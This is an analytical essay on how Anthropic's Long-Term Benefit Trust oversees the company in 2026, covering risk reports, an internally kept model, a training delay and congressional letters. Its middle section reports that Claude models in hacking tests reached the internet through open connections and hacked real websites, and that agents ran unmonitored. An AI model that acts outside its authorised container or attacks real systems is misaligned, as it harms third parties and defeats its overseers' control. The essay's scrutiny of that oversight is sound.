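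thezvi lists other lapses that the report disclosed. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let agents with access to sensitive resources operate without monitoring or restrictions. He thought better of the company for admitting all this. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, he wrote, but not that Anthropic would choose to reveal them.

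The report also covered Model 2, which Anthropic has decided to use only internally. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi suggested that Anthropic might be keeping it private because it is specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. The trustees could reasonably want to know which reason applies, because a model kept inside the company for its research ability adds to the risk of runaway progress even if it is never released.

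This would have been a good report for the trustees to use their new right to request an external review. The only direct evidence on whether they did is one sentence by thezvi (Mowshowitz), who wrote that they had not. The terms of METR's October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, also suggest that the trustees did not request it, because Anthropic kept a veto that it would not have had over a review they requested. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report.

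The trustees may have had good reasons to wait. If they knew that METR was already reading the report, a second request could have seemed redundant. They also received the August report within days of losing Cuéllar to Anthropic's management, which left three trustees, one of whom had joined in July. Still, a request would have required very little of them, since it needed no board vote and would not have delayed any product.

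### The models that entered real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real computer systems during testing. Tests of hacking ability are supposed to run in a closed environment with artificial targets. According to thezvi, Anthropic had accidentally left an internet connection open 141,006 times, and in three incidents the models hacked real websites. The company noticed only when similar events at OpenAI led it to review old tests.

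Anthropic must regularly brief the trustees on capability tests, so they are entitled to hear about this subject. But the policy sets no deadline for telling them about an accident, and only the board must be told promptly of a serious breach.

Two weeks after the disclosure, the trustees received a Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that it monitored its models well enough to notice if they behaved badly. thezvi replied that the company had not noticed these intrusions until it went looking for them. A trustee with no background in machine learning could have raised that objection with the staff the same day.

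Congress provides a useful comparison because its questions were public. Rep. Casar's office (2026) published an August 10 letter to Amodei that complained about the three hacks and asked for the logs. Anthropic answered on August 24, but Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the answer insufficient in a second letter on September 2. The company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. It had also not addressed how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment meant to confine it.

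The trustees probably have better access than a congressman does, because their right to request information from the company seems to cover the logs of an accident like this. They might have seen every log by mid-August, or they might never have asked. The public can check what Casar wanted and which answers he didn't get, but not what the trustees did.

The trustees could also have questioned Anthropic's defence of itself. In a letter to Congress, the company described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this account, according to Calvin's criticisms as Mowshowitz lists them, and Amodei agreed that the matter could have been handled better. An error in setting up a test explains how the models got onto the internet, but not why they attacked real companies once they were there. If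 the trustees pressed that point in private, they may have helped bring about the correction, but Calvin, Casar or Anthropic's own researchers could have done so too.

### The training delay of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

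Anthropic did not need the trustees' approval for this. Their approval rights apply when Anthropic wants to go ahead, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the company free to pause even when no rule requires it. But the trustees should have heard about the plan, because their regular briefings must cover model training.

Amodei had been calling for AI developers to pace their frontier work since at least October, and Anthropic had told investors on November 10 that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Either would be enough to explain the delay without pressure from the trustees. The trustees are supposed to want delays for the sake of safety, but crediting them with this one would take direct evidence, such as a statement by a trustee or a dated request to the board.

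### What the trustees have said themselves

Most of what trustees have said in public comes from Anthropic's announcements of their appointments. When Ben Bernanke joined in July, he said that AI's future would depend partly "on the institutions we build around it", according to Anthropic, and promised to contribute in any way he could. Chris Stubbs told Kahn in a statement that he used AI tools in his research every day and, as a grandfather, wanted to help ensure that AI benefited humanity in the long term. Both men were explaining why they had accepted the job, and neither had yet taken part in a decision he could discuss.

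The trust has a more substantial platform in the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, in which Anthropic (2026) assesses its progress towards its charter. The company set itself five goals:

- solving the technical problems of AI safety
- making AI safety a universal practice backed by law
- strengthening democracy and global stability
- expanding prosperity
- sharing AI's benefits with everyone

Anthropic's assessment takes up twelve pages of the report, and the trust's closing commentary takes up no more than two. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Anthropic plans to publish a report like this every year.

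A signed commentary by the trustees could be the most useful document the trust produces. It is better evidence of their views than a company announcement or a second-hand account of a private conversation. Anthropic cannot dismiss criticism in it as a rumour, and if the trustees ask for something specific, readers can check a year later whether they got it.

The trustees' comments are limited evidence of their influence, though. They appear in the company's own publication, beside its account of its successes, where people tend to be polite. A trustee who had lost an argument about a model's release might be unable to describe it without revealing confidential information. A trustee who claimed credit for a decision would be judging their own performance, so the claim would carry more weight if an executive or a director confirmed it.

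Anthropic's policy is reliable evidence of what the trustees were entitled to, because anyone can hold the company to the published text. Anthropic's description of the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI is much weaker evidence that the trust acts as one, because the company benefits if people believe it. The report that trustees encouraged the limited release of Mythos bears more directly on their influence than either, but it is second-hand.

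### How often the trustees meet

The policy requires regular briefings for the trustees but doesn't specify how often, and Kahn's account of their advisory work gives no schedule either. The frequency matters a lot because Anthropic changed the policy five times between late February and early July 2026. Monthly meetings with management could have let the trustees discuss each version separately, instead of several at once as quarterly meetings would have required.

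Whether the trustees meet without anyone from the company also matters. When executives present their plans and stay for the discussion, a doubtful trustee has to challenge them in person. Trustees who talk among themselves first can find out whether others share the doubt, and can agree on what evidence would settle it before anyone commits to a view.

Listed American companies must disclose how many times their board met in the past year and name any director who attended fewer than three quarters of the meetings. Anthropic will have to do this for its directors now that its shares trade publicly. The trust is a separate body, and loops noted before the listing that it did not have to make its own public filings. The company could easily publish the same figures for the trustees without revealing anything confidential about its models.

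### Why silence is hard to interpret

The absence of a public refusal by the trustees doesn't show whether executives listen to them or ignore them. If the trustees objected to a clause in a draft of the policy and the executives removed it before the board voted, the public would see a policy without the clause and no sign of a dispute. The public would see the same thing if the draft had never contained the clause and the trustees had approved it without much thought.

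The lack of a visible clash is still some evidence about the trustees' influence. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the trustees have real influence or none, and that influential trustees would get through a period like this one without a visible clash 80% of the time, while trustees without influence always would. After one quiet period, the chance that they are influential falls from 50% to about 44%. After four, it falls to about 29%. These figures are invented, but they show why a short silence is only weak evidence that the trustees lack influence, and why that evidence gets stronger the longer the silence lasts.

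How much to read into a lack of visible requests from the trustees also depends on what happened in the meantime. They have been able to request external reviews only since April 2026, and may not yet have received a Risk Report that needed their approval. Jay Kreps, the only director they appointed who has left, resigned. But the events they could have responded to in 2026 included a rewritten policy, filters that had been off for eleven months, and models that broke into real companies. If they make no visible request in such a year, that counts against them more than it would in a quiet year.
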